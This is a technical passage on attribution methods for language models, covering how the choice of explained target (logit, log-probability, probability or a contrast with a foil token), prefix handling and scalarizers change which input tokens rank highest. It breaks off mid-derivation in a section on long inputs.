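An attribution for a predicted token can explain its logit, its probability, its log-probability, or the difference between its logit and another token's. This choice often changes which input tokens rank highest, even with the same model, method and text. Switching between probability and log-probability doesn't change the ranking from gradient norms or gradient-times-input, but it can change the ranking from Integrated Gradients.

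### From the logit to the log-probability

The log-probability of a token $t$ is its logit minus a term that depends on every logit:

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The derivative of the second term is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum itself. This gives the gradient of each logit $z_v$ a weight of $e^{z_v}$ divided by the total, which is the probability $p_v$. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of the logit minus a probability-weighted average over all logits:

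$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v = \sum_v p_v\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_v)$$

The second form holds because the probabilities sum to 1. It shows that attributing the log-probability compares the token with every entry in the vocabulary, giving likely entries the most weight, while attributing the logit involves no comparison.

Suppose a model reads "The dog" and has only two words in its vocabulary, "barks" and "sleeps". "The" adds 10 to both logits, and "dog" adds 2 to the logit of "barks". With $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 when "The" and "dog" are present, the logits are

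$$z_{\text{barks}} = 10a + 2b \qquad z_{\text{sleeps}} = 10a$$

"Barks" has a logit of 12 and a probability of 0.881. The table shows the gradient-times-input scores for different targets.

| Input token | Logit | Log-probability | Probability | Logit after subtracting $10a$ from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 2 |

"The" ranks first for the logit and last for the other two targets. The final column gives the scores after subtracting $10a$ from both logits. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so "barks" still has a probability of 0.881, but the logit score for "The" drops from 10 to 0. Subtracting a constant would not change the scores, because its gradient is zero.

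Real language models allow the same kind of shift. If $y$ is the model's final vector, adding a vector $u$ to every row of the unembedding matrix adds $u \cdot y$ to every logit, and this amount depends on the text. Each token's probability stays the same, but the logit attributions could be very different. Ordinary training doesn't favour either version, because its loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, is the same for both. If the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the unembedding needs its own copy before the change is made. Subtracting the average of all logits from the target logit before computing the attribution removes any such shift.

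The log-probability has a different weakness. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 1,000 words that don't fit the sentence, each with a logit of 0. "The" is now important because it puts the two verbs far ahead of those 1,000 words.

| Target | Method | The | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "barks" | Gradient-times-input | 10 | 2 |
| Logit of "barks" | Occlusion | 10 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "barks" | Gradient-times-input | 0.05 | 0.25 |
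| Log-probability of "barks" | Occlusion | 4.78 | 0.58 |
| Logit of "barks" minus logit of "sleeps" | Either | 0 | 2 |

The 1,000 other words together have a probability of only 0.5%, so they barely affect the gradient of the log-probability. When occlusion removes "The" completely, the probability of "barks" falls from 88% to 0.7%. The two methods agree exactly on the logit but rank the tokens in opposite orders for the log-probability. The choice of target can therefore determine whether two methods disagree.

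### Probability and log-probability

The gradients of the probability and the log-probability point in the same direction:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t \, \nabla \log p_t$$

The gradient of the probability $p_t$ is the gradient of $\log p_t$ multiplied by $p_t$. At any single input, this scales every input token's gradient by the same positive number, so gradient norms and gradient-times-input rank the tokens identically whether the target is the probability or the log-probability.

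Occlusion also ranks tokens in the same order for the probability and the log-probability when they are sorted from the most positive score to the most negative. The order can differ when they are sorted by magnitude. Suppose removing token A lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, while removing token B raises it from 0.5 to 0.85. B has the larger effect on the probability (0.35 against 0.30), but A has the larger effect on the log-probability (0.92 against 0.53).

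Integrated Gradients can rank tokens differently for the probability and the log-probability because $p_t$ changes along the path from the baseline. For example, the probability might start at 0.00002, reach 0.01 and end at 0.9. The rise to 0.01 accounts for 58% of the increase in log-probability but only 1% of the increase in probability. Tokens that matter mainly at the start of the path, when the model is ruling out most of the vocabulary, can therefore rank high for the log-probability and low for the probability.

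The same reasoning explains a result from Bastings and colleagues, whose models with planted shortcut tokens chose between two labels. These models turn a single logit $f$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, which gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla f$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is again the same for every token, so the logit and the probability should give identical rankings for any plain gradient method. With two labels, the logit equals $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so it already compares the two labels, and any shift common to both of their scores cancels out.

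Along a path, $p(1-p)$ is largest where $p$ is near 0.5 and close to zero where $p$ is near 0 or 1. In one example, the logit is $f = 3x_1 + 4x_2^2$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients scores $x_1$ at 3 and $x_2$ at 4 for the logit, but at about 0.30 and 0.20 for the probability. The order reverses because the probability rises mostly near the start of the path, where $x_2^2$ is still growing slowly. Gradient-times-input ranks $x_2$ first for both targets.

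In the experiments, switching from logits to probabilities made a clear difference only for Integrated Gradients. On BERT with the mask baseline and 1,000 steps, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision by 0.10 to 0.41 in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Precision fell most for the single-token shortcut in the Toxicity dataset, from 0.69 to 0.28.

On BERT with an all-zero baseline, it made no difference whether the logit or the probability was explained. This is expected if layer normalisation keeps the output, and therefore $p(1-p)$, the same along almost the whole path. The LSTM has no such normalisation at its input, and its precision on single tokens in IMDb fell from 0.99 for the logit to 0.78 for the probability.

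On BERT, the precision of the signed mean still differed by up to 0.04 between the two targets, although multiplying every score by the same positive number can't change their order. Rounding error from layer normalisation is a likely cause.

These guarantees for the logit apply only to models with two labels. An image classifier with 1,000 labels can give different rankings for the logit and the log-probability, just as a language model can. The problem is probably more common in language models, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens and several are often plausible at once.

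### Three scores for the same predicted token

Nguyen tested the choice of target on OLMoE-1B-7B, a left-to-right language model. The model answered the first 120 validation questions from Natural Questions Open, a question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline to explain the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated tokens, then compared the rankings of the prompt tokens.

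| Targets compared | Spearman correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Changing the target therefore replaced two or three of the top five tokens on average. The correlations are similar to those of about 0.4 to 0.6 that Krishna and colleagues found between LIME and other methods on news sentences. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that changing the target can affect attributions about as much as changing the method.

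The lowest agreement was between the probability and the log-probability. Nguyen concludes that even transformations that preserve the order of the outputs can reorder the input tokens, and explains that the probability rescales the gradient by the token's own probability. At a single input, this rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged, so plain gradient methods rank the tokens the same way for both targets. The reordering depends on the path, so the 0.47 doesn't apply to gradient norms or gradient-times-input.

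Some of the disagreement may also come from numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many feedforward blocks. The selection can switch abruptly along the path, and the gradients don't capture the resulting jumps in the output. In a test on 60 of the questions with 200 steps, the sum of the scores for the logit typically differed from the correct total by 47%. Holding the selection fixed reduced the error to 17%. Errors this large could affect the three rankings differently. Repeating the comparison with a fixed selection, or on a model without experts, would show how much disagreement remains.

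### Why this token instead of that one?

Many questions about a prediction already include an alternative. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 might predict "barking", and someone might ask why it preferred this to "crying". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three attribution methods to such questions. They call the predicted token the target and the alternative the foil, and they explain the difference between the two outputs. For logits, the gradient with respect to input token $i$ becomes

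$$g_i^* = \nabla_{x_i}(z_t - z_f)$$

The contrastive gradient norm is the L1 norm of $g_i^*$, and contrastive gradient-times-input is $g_i^* \cdot x_i$. Contrastive erasure, a form of occlusion, measures how much $z_t - z_f$ falls when the analyst sets a token's embedding to zero.

This removes the choice between logits and log-probabilities. Both log-probabilities contain the same sum over the vocabulary, which cancels:

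$$\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f$$

Any shift common to all the logits also cancels. The earlier formula for the log-probability can be read as an average of the contrasts with every possible foil, weighted by each foil's probability.

Attributions for the same prediction can differ and all be correct, because they can explain different things. In the example with the dog, ordinary gradient-times-input gives the highest score to "from", the last word of the input. A verb ending in "-ing" has to follow it, but "crying" and "walking" would fit there too, not just "barking". When "crying" is the foil, "dog" stands out because dogs typically bark. "Stop" stands out when the foil is "walking", because people are more likely to want to stop barking than walking.

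*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) defines a contrastive attribution as the target's attribution minus the foil's. This definition is correct for gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, so an analyst can score each candidate token once and get every contrast by subtraction. It doesn't work for gradient norms. If the target's gradient is $(3, 0)$ and the foil's is $(0, 3)$, both have an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0, but subtracting the gradients first gives a norm of 6. For norms, the paper correctly subtracts the gradients first.

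### Tests on grammar and with people

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores find the word that determines which form is grammatical. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Here the target is the acceptable word, "herself", the foil is "himself", and the evidence is "Katherine". They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence word, averaged over sentences, so a perfect score is 1.

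The table averages their results over 11 sets of sentences for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Random scores reach 0.57 on both models because there are few words to rank.

| Method | GPT-2, target only | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, target only | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
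| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Adding a foil improves every average, but only contrastive erasure on GPT-Neo clearly succeeds. Most gains are small, and gradient-times-input on GPT-Neo is no better than chance even with a foil.

Explanations of GPT-2 sometimes score worse with a foil. When the model has to choose between a singular and a plural noun directly after "that", gradient-times-input scores 0.98 without a foil and 0.60 with one. The 0.98 is probably misleading, because gradient-times-input often favours the last word of the input, which in these sentences is the evidence. When an adjective separates "that" from the noun, the method scores 0.35 without a foil and 0.48 with one. Yin and Neubig similarly found that foils usually helped more when the evidence was further from the prediction.

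The test also favours contrastive scores by design. "Katherine" explains why the model predicted "herself" rather than "himself", but other words may better explain why it predicted a pronoun at all. A score for the target alone reflects both, so it can be correct even if it doesn't rank "Katherine" first.

In a second test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They gave 4,000 answers across five conditions, on sentences chosen so that GPT-2 was right half the time.

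| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient-times-input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient-times-input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations significantly improved students' accuracy, but the evidence is weak, with a combined effect of 1.5 percentage points and a p-value of 0.050. If each condition had 800 answers, contrastive explanations led to 13 more correct guesses for gradient-times-input and 12 more for erasure. When GPT-2 was wrong, students with contrastive explanations were right 52% of the time, little better than chance. The increase in how often students found erasure useful is much more convincing.

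### Methods still disagree about the same contrast

Attribution methods can still disagree when they use the same target and foil. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a contrastive method that follows contributions to the logits through the layers of a transformer.

The model's final vector is the sum of what each layer has added, so each logit splits into one part per layer. ALTI-Logit divides the part from each attention step among the positions it drew on. The vector at each position already mixes information from several input tokens, so the method also estimates each token's share of the mixture. Suppose two vectors add 10 and 4 to a logit, and "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second. "Upon" then gets a score of $5 + 1 = 6$. To explain a contrast, the analyst subtracts each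 input token's score for the foil from its score for the target. These scores leave out what the feedforward steps add directly to the logits, which the ALTI-Logit paper analyses separately.

In one example, GPT-2 chose between "has" and "have" after a subject whose main noun was "report". ALTI-Logit identified "report" as the reason for the singular verb. The contrastive gradient norm, gradient-times-input and erasure did not, and they disagreed with one another.

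Ferrando and colleagues repeated the grammar test on nine of the BLiMP sets and two further datasets. They dropped two sets because words such as "many" in "many people have" also show whether the verb should be plural, so a method could be right without highlighting the noun. ALTI-Logit and a simpler version that ignores mixing consistently ranked the expected evidence higher than the gradient and erasure methods did. Tracking the mixing helped most clearly when the evidence was far from the verb. These results support ALTI-Logit, provided that the models rely on the grammatically relevant words.

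### Choosing the foil

One objection is that contrastive explanations replace one arbitrary choice with another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every target has 49,999 possible foils (tokens to contrast it with), and an analyst could pick the one that gives the most appealing explanation.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language model failures, shows how much judgement can go into choosing a contrast token. The target is the token the model ranked highest at the point of failure. The foil, or contrast token, is the highest-ranked of the model's ten most likely tokens that would plausibly lead to a more correct continuation. If there is none, the researchers look through the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, such as Qwen3-1.7B for Qwen3-0.6B. If that fails too, they choose a suitable token by hand. This procedure limits the analyst's freedom,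 but two people could still disagree about what counts as plausible.

Defenders of contrastive attribution can reply that a foil makes the question explicit. Attributing the log-probability also uses foils, but it averages over the whole vocabulary without showing which alternatives dominated. The logit has no stated comparison, so a meaningless shift can affect its attributions.

Yin and Neubig offer some evidence that the exact foil often matters little, because many foils produce similar attributions. They took common words as targets, paired each with 10,000 foils in 500 sentences from Wikipedia, and grouped the foils whose attributions were similar. One group for the target "he" contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers", and one for "man" contained mostly inanimate nouns, such as "ship", "glass" and "wood".

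This answers only part of the objection. The grouping algorithm always produces groups, and the examples don't measure how much attributions vary within them. Ruling out foils of the same grammatical type can also require different evidence. For the target "black", colours and nationalities formed separate groups of foils, and the foils "crying" and "walking" gave different explanations for "barking". An analyst can check whether the choice of foil matters by computing attributions for the contrast with each of the model's most likely alternatives and reporting how often the top input token changes.

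Attribution can also explain the whole distribution without naming a token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of the gradient norm. Semantic Scope explains the logit of one token. Temperature Scope explains the length of the model's final vector, which affects how concentrated the probabilities are. Fisher Scope explains movement of the final vector in the direction that would change the distribution most. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability, this direction is the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix. Fisher Scope then ranks input tokens in the same order as the L2 norm of the contrastive gradient, without requiring a chosen foil.

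Liu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. Fisher Scope did better than Semantic Scope in all 12 combinations of model and task, although several differences were close to the margin of error. They found this surprising because the test depends on the correct token, which Fisher Scope never uses.

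This result is less surprising given that the test measures a log-probability, which depends on all the logits, whereas Semantic Scope explains only one. The raw logit may therefore have been the wrong target for this test. A fairer test of whether ignoring the target helps would also include the gradient norm of the correct token's log-probability.

### Comparisons that mix targets

If two methods explain different numbers, their disagreement may come from the methods, the targets or both. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, used attributions to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. For each word in a story, they scored the ten words before it using GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2. They used the gradient norm, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients to explain the logit, but erasure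 to explain the probability.

The gradient norm and gradient-times-input predicted brain activity significantly better than erasure and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients also used the logit, so a difference in target can't explain its weaker result. A difference in target could partly explain erasure's weaker result.

The mismatch could matter more in this study than in a comparison of rankings, because Rahimi and colleagues combined scores from many different predictions. Suppose removing a word halves the probability of the next word. The erasure score is 0.25 if the probability was 0.5, but only 0.0005 if it was 0.001. Words before a surprising continuation would therefore get tiny scores even when they had a large relative effect. With the log-probability, the score would be 0.69 in both cases. Erasure could also have used the logit with almost no extra computation, because the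 model computes logits before probabilities in every run.

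## What is being explained when the output is a whole generated answer?

Attributions for a generated answer depend on which part of the answer the analyst explains and on whether the model's own earlier words can receive credit. In one experiment, excluding those words changed about two of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens on average, even though the model, method and answers stayed the same.

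A classifier leaves less room for such choices. A loan model may have two possible outputs and an image classifier 1,000, and neither model's output becomes part of its input. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{47}$ different answers of ten tokens, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The difficulty comes from generating text, so it doesn't arise when BERT reads a film review and assigns it a label from a fixed list. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models that answer questions about images, where the image can affect later words through earlier ones.

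### Three questions about one translation

Suppose a user prompts a model to translate "The dog is black" into French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", its input is the prompt and the generated prefix, "Le chien est". Nguyen uses this example to separate three questions.

| Question | Output to explain | Tokens that can receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir"? | noir | Prompt and generated prefix |
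| Which prompt tokens helped, given "Le chien est"? | noir | Prompt |
| Which prompt tokens account for the translation? | Le chien est noir | Prompt |

If every token can receive credit, the prefix may get most of it, because "Le chien est" makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, "black" should rank first.

To exclude the prefix, the analyst holds it fixed, so the model still reads it but the attribution method doesn't vary it. With Integrated Gradients, the baseline for each prefix token is its real embedding, so its embedding stays constant along the path and the token scores exactly zero.

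For the gradient norm, gradient-times-input and occlusion of single tokens, holding the prefix fixed only removes the prefix tokens from the list of scored tokens. The prompt tokens keep their scores, and therefore their order. Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values vary several tokens together, so holding the prefix fixed can also change the order of the prompt tokens. An example is the function $f = 3ac + 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ stand for prompt tokens, $c$ stands for a prefix token, and all three equal 1. From an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $a$ a score of 1.5, $b$ a score of 2 and $c$ a score of 1.5. If $c$ stays at 1 along the whole path, $a$ gets 3 and $b$ still gets 2, so $a$ now ranks above $b$.

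To explain the whole translation, the analyst can use its log-probability, which has one term for each generated token:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the generated token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before it. For most attribution methods, though not gradient norms, the score for a sum of outputs is the sum of their scores, and an analyst can likewise subtract scores to get a contrast. The analyst can therefore explain each generated token with its prefix held fixed and add the scores, as in this table of invented scores.

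| Prompt token | Le | chien | est | noir | Whole translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| dog | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| black | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

"Black" ranks first for "noir", but "dog" ranks first for the translation.

Admoni and colleagues computed attributions for Llama's answers and for its explanations, and the two correlated only weakly to moderately. The attribution for one part of a model's output can therefore be a poor guide to the attribution for another part. Nguyen doesn't measure how attributions for a single token compare with those for a whole answer.

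### What a small prompt share means

Nguyen also measured how much credit goes to the model's own words, using the OLMoE answers from the experiment on logits and probabilities. The table gives each part's share of the absolute Integrated Gradients scores when every token can receive credit.

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
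| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The template tokens mark where the text and each turn of the chat begin. Much of their share falls on the token that opens the text, which gets a lot of attention in many models although it carries no content. Without the template tokens, the prefix has 45% of the remaining attribution and the question 39%, even though the prefix is short. The answers had at most 16 tokens, so on average at most 7.5 generated tokens came before the one being explained. The prefix might get an even larger share in longer answers, but the experiment didn't include any.

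When Nguyen held the prefix fixed, the resulting ranking of the prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking, and the two top-five lists shared 56% of their tokens. As with the choice of target, numerical error in Integrated Gradients on this model may have caused some of the change.

An attribution share only divides credit among tokens. It doesn't measure what would happen if a token were missing, so a 25% share for the question doesn't show that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls that inference the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose the model writes "noir" only when "black" and all three prefix tokens are present. Each of the four tokens then has a Shapley value of ¼. The prompt gets 25% of the credit, yet removing "black" alone prevents "noir". With the prefix held fixed, "black" gets all the credit.

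The prefix also carries information from the prompt. The model wrote "chien" because the prompt contained "dog", so some of the credit given to "chien" belongs to "dog". Holding the prefix fixed misses this indirect influence, because it measures only what the prompt contributes once the prefix is known.

This matters in Nguyen's example of a summary that contains an invented fact. If the earlier words of the summary get most of the credit, a developer might blame the way the model continues its own text and ignore the source document. Nguyen's solution is to hold the summary so far fixed and attribute only to the document. That works if the model misreads the document when it generates the false word. But if the model misread a name two sentences earlier and is now repeating it, the document may still get little credit. The analyst would then have to explain the first occurrence of the name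 or the whole summary.

Before chat models became common, machine translation researchers studied how much a prediction depends on the source sentence and how much on the prefix generated so far. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured these relative contributions and found that models trained on more data relied more on the source. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) introduced a way to measure the two separately. The method adds random noise to the embeddings of only the source or only the prefix and records how much the output probability varies. The two results don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a large effect of the prefix doesn't automatically make the source look unimportant.

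### Turning an answer into one number

An attribution method explains a number, but a generated answer is text. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns the answer into a number. If the model provides probabilities, they vary the prompt and, for each changed prompt, average the log-probabilities of the original answer's tokens.

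Other researchers use the sum, including Admoni and colleagues and Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *DeltaTrace*. For a single answer, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, so they rank the prompt tokens identically unless the method adds a penalty that depends on the size of the scores, as some versions of LIME do. The choice matters when comparing outputs of different lengths. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each step in a model's written reasoning depends on the prompt and on every earlier step. It uses the average because a sum would tend to give longer steps larger scores.

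Minor words can outweigh important ones in both the sum and the average. Suppose removing a fact from the prompt lowers the probability of the key word in an answer from 0.9 to 0.01, a fall of 4.5 in log-probability. Removing a style instruction lowers the log-probability of each of 200 other tokens by 0.03, a total of 6. The instruction then ranks above the fact. The analyst can avoid this by explaining only the key word, but that requires holding the earlier part of the answer fixed, which hides any influence the prompt has through it.

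When a commercial model returns text without probabilities, as some do, the analyst can vary the prompt, let the model write a new answer, and measure how similar it is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues test several measures of similarity. One compares embeddings of the two complete answers. BERTScore matches individual tokens by their embeddings, and BARTScore uses the probability that a second model would write the original answer if given the new one. Another uses a model to estimate whether one answer logically follows from the other.

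Similarity and log-probability can give the same prompt word very different scores. If removing the word makes the original answer slightly less likely, the model may still write exactly the same answer, in which case the word gets a similarity score of zero. If the removal makes the model write "starts" instead of "begins", the log-probability of the original answer may fall sharply while the similarity barely changes. When the model writes a new answer, an early change can also affect everything after it, so text similarity can capture some of the indirect influence that a fixed answer excludes.

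Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these options on summaries of 100 news articles and answers to 200 questions about short passages. Rankings based on BERTScore and on a version of BARTScore that uses a summarisation model had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for the summaries and 0.83 for the answers. Rankings based on log-probability clearly differed from those based on similarity, with a cosine similarity between log-probability scores and scores from the same BARTScore version of about 0.61 for the summaries and 0.78 for the answers. Two analysts could therefore reach different attributions simply because only one had access to the model's probabilities.

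Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available. In their deletion tests, attributions usually did best when the test used the same scalarizer as the attribution, but log-probability attributions did well under all three scalarizers. In their user study, however, 55% to 60% of the 88 machine learning practitioners thought that the BERTScore attributions better explained how the model produced a summary, compared with 34% to 35% for log-probability. The researchers suggest that having access only to the model's text output may sometimes be no disadvantage. But participants saw only the article, the summary and the highlighted words, so they could judge which explanation looked plausible, not which words the model had used.

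### Target words with several tokens

The analyst may want to explain a single word in the answer, and that word may span several tokens. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in models that translate spoken English into French, Italian or Spanish. Its method masks parts of the audio to find out why a model produced the feminine form of a word rather than the masculine, or the reverse.

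In one Italian sentence, the model wrote "studentessa" (female student), and the alternative was "studente" (male student). The tokenizer splits "studentessa" into "studente" and "ssa", so both words start with the same token. Explaining only the first token of each word would be useless, because the contrast between two identical tokens is zero whatever the speaker says.

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens gives 0.899 for "studentessa" and 0.908 for "studente", which makes the masculine form look more likely. But the 0.908 covers every word that starts with "studente", including "studentessa", so the probability of the masculine word is at most $0.908 - 0.899 = 0.009$. Averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.948 for the feminine form and 0.908 for the masculine. This correctly ranks the feminine form first, but still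 makes the masculine form look far too likely.

Conti and colleagues adopt a correction that takes word boundaries into account. For a word $w$ with tokens $w_i$, it is

$$p(w) = \prod_i p(w_i) \cdot \frac{p(\text{a new word starts after } w)}{p(\text{a new word starts where } w \text{ does})}$$

With the correction, the probability of "studente" is 0.004. In this sentence, "ssa" almost always follows "studente", so a new word is very unlikely to start there.

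The correction is sound, but it made little difference to the results. Conti and colleagues found fewer than ten cases in which the simple product ranked the alternative above the word the model chose. They also masked the highest-scoring parts of the audio and counted how often the model switched to the other gender. The correction and the simple product didn't differ significantly in any of the three languages, while averaging did significantly worse in French. The correction matters most when one candidate word is the beginning of another.

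The way of contrasting the two words had a much larger effect. Subtracting the probability of the alternative from that of the chosen word gave almost the same attributions as ignoring the alternative, with a correlation of 0.93 in French. The alternative was often so unlikely that subtracting its probability changed little. Conti and colleagues instead used the chosen word's share of the combined probability:

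$$\frac{p(t)}{p(t) + p(f)}$$

where $t$ is the target and $f$ the foil. This reduced the correlation to 0.33. The share depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which for single tokens is the same logit contrast that Yin and Neubig used.

### Passing credit back through the generated text

Suppose a prompt contains three facts: Tom has 3 apples, buys 4 more, and gives away 2. The model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then "7 − 2 = 5". If the analyst explains the second line while holding the first fixed, the last fact may get nearly all the credit, because the model can copy the 7 from the first line.

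Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that passes credit for generated text back to the prompt. It starts with scores from any attribution method for how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 for each generated sentence. With invented numbers, the result might be:

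| Generated line | Tom has 3 | He buys 4 | He gives away 2 | "3 + 4 = 7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| 7 − 2 = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last line gives 0.6 of its credit to "3 + 4 = 7", and that 0.6 is split equally between the first two facts. The three facts end up with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Direct scores alone would have credited only the third fact.

If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled scores, CAGE computes

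$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term contains direct influence, the second contains influence through one generated sentence, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can influence only later ones. The credit that reaches the prompt sums to 1 for every generated sentence.

This fixed total means that CAGE can't show that the prompt mattered little. If a model recalls a fact from its training and the prompt has only a tiny effect on the first sentence of its answer, CAGE still rescales that effect to 1. Setting negative scores to zero also removes any evidence against the output. Walker and Ewetz defend both steps because scores passed through many sentences can otherwise grow very large or flip their sign. In a deletion test on a model with 14 billion parameters, where lower is better, the complete method scored 0.139, compared with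 0.179 for direct scores from a perturbation method. Without the rescaling, it scored 0.183, slightly worse than the direct scores.

CAGE also assumes that influence carries over in proportion, whatever the reason for it. In one example, the model lists three facts from its prompt, and CAGE is used to explain the second and third. It also gives credit to the prompt sentence behind the first. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model keeps track of which facts it has already used, but the later sentences might depend on the first only for its format, and CAGE would still credit that prompt sentence. Wei and colleagues avoid this assumption by reporting the effect of each step on each later step without multiplying effects along a chain.

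Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE's largest reported gains, 40% on average and up to 134%, were on maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. The measure, attribution coverage, is the number of original sentences that each receive between half and one and a half times an equal share, $1/n$, of the total attribution, where $n$ is the number of original sentences. It is based on the assumption that these sentences all matter about equally.

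This is a weak test, because a method that gives every sentence the same score can get a perfect result. With $n$ original sentences and $m$ irrelevant ones, each original sentence gets a share of $1/(n+m)$, which is within the accepted range if $m \le n$. In the example Walker and Ewetz illustrate, the relevant sentences are the odd-numbered ones, so the irrelevant ones can't outnumber them. Identical scores would therefore give a coverage of 1, while none of the averages they report is above 0.64. CAGE may score well partly because passing credit backwards spreads it more evenly.

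The deletion tests are more convincing. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than direct scores in all 120 comparisons, with an average gain of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets. The gain varied with the underlying method. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the maths problems, it was 21% with a perturbation method but only 4% with Integrated Gradients.

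The interpretation of these gains depends on which text counts as the original output. If it is only the final sentence, with the model's reasoning held fixed, the gains are surprising, because direct scores are designed for exactly that case. If it includes the reasoning, CAGE has an advantage over direct scores for the final sentence, because removing "Tom has 3" makes the reasoning step "3 + 4 = 7" unlikely.

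In that case, a fairer comparison would add up the direct scores for every generated sentence, so that each fact gets credit at the step that uses it. Liang and colleagues explain the complete response this way, but with a different attribution method. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, their method did better than six others on 10 of 13 tasks in a similar deletion test. They didn't include CAGE, so it's unclear whether passing credit backwards improves on explaining the complete response directly.

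## Do attributions diverge more on long inputs?

A prompt can contain whole documents, so an attribution for a generated answer may rank thousands of tokens. Attributions often agree less on longer inputs, but part of the drop comes from how agreement is measured. For example, two methods can pick the same top tokens in a 1,000-token text and still have a rank correlation close to zero. The best-supported causes of real divergence are that perturbation methods use too few samples and that the same evidence appears more than once in the text, though neither affects every method.

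### The same top five and a falling correlation

Suppose two methods rank the same five tokens at the top, in the same order, and each puts all the other tokens in random order. Their top-5 agreement is 1 however long the text is.

Spearman's coefficient behaves differently. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $m = n - 5$ the number in random order. The top five add nothing to the sum of squared rank differences. Two random rankings of $m$ items have an average coefficient of 0, so their squared differences must add up to $m(m^2-1)/6$ on average. Putting this sum into the formula for all $n$ tokens gives

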